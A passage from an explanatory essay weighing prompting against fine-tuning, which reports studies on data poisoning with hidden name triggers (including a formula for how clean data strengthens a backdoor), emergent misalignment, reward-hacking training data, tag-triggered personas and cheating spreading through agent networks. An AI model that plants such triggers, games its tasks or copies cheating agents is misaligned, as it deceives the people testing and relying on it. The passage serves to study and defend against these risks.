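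Automated tests can miss problems. The models that Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned looked almost normal on general alignment questions, with at most 2% of answers misaligned. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, two models whose training runs differed only in their random starting point complied with 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, so one test of one run could mislead.

Checking the training data in batches has a weakness too, because clean data in one batch can make poisoned data in another far more effective. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 old-fashioned bird names, with the name Michael at the start of each request. When they asked it about other subjects, again with the name Michael, only 8.1% of its answers sounded like the 19th century. They repeated the training with the same 600 examples plus 20,000 clean ones, which paired requests from James or Alice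 with modern bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while it stayed low for other names.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the odd behaviour goes with the task or with the name. Clean examples of the same task show that it goes with the name. A simple statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that the model picks up as

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

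where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. In an experiment of that size, where the hidden behaviour was answering in German, the measured rates were 0% and 72%.

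The same thing happened on a smaller scale with examples of reward hacking. Training on these examples alone produced 6.7% misaligned answers under the system prompt used in training. The rate was 15.7% when they made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate barely changed. If the volunteer's letters all carry his signature, a model trained on those letters alone could therefore pass a test, while one trained on the whole archive misbehaves whenever the signature appears. The models were small and the data was deliberately constructed, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident.

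Prompts can contain such triggers too. Berczi and colleagues put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed in ordinary answers without tags. Llama then adopted the persona mainly when a question had the tags. However, the tags were visible to anyone who read the prompt.

A prompt written by one caseworker affects only her own conversations, but one built into the charity's website affects every visitor, as a fine-tuned model would. Text can also spread from one prompt to another. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated after one round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents gave warnings, the figure stayed at 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task.

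### The case for each route

Prompting leaves the model's safety training in place, whereas fine-tuning can weaken it even when the data is harmless. Deleting harmful text from a prompt is also much easier than removing its effects from a model's weights.

The argument for fine-tuning is that the work happens before anyone uses the model. A developer can clean the data, stop training early, test the result and then leave it unchanged. A long prompt tends to change whenever somebody adds a letter or updates the manual, and each change could alter the model's behaviour without anyone testing it. As few as two reckless replies were enough to affect Gemini. When Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions and answers without documents, the models became somewhat harder to mislead.

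However, the charity can get much of this advantage with a prompt. It can settle on one version, test it on ordinary and unsafe requests, and repeat the tests after each change. A fine-tuned model can't be made as readable as a prompt. Fine-tuning also doesn't keep untrusted text away from the model, since every new client's message still goes into the prompt.

This favours prompting for an organisation that has a few hundred examples and the time to read them. The argument is weaker for a company whose agents add thousands of entries a day to a shared record, because nobody there reads the prompt either. No experiment has yet given a leading model of late 2026 the same harmful examples, mixed with hundreds of good ones, both in a prompt and through fine-tuning, so the size of the difference is unknown.
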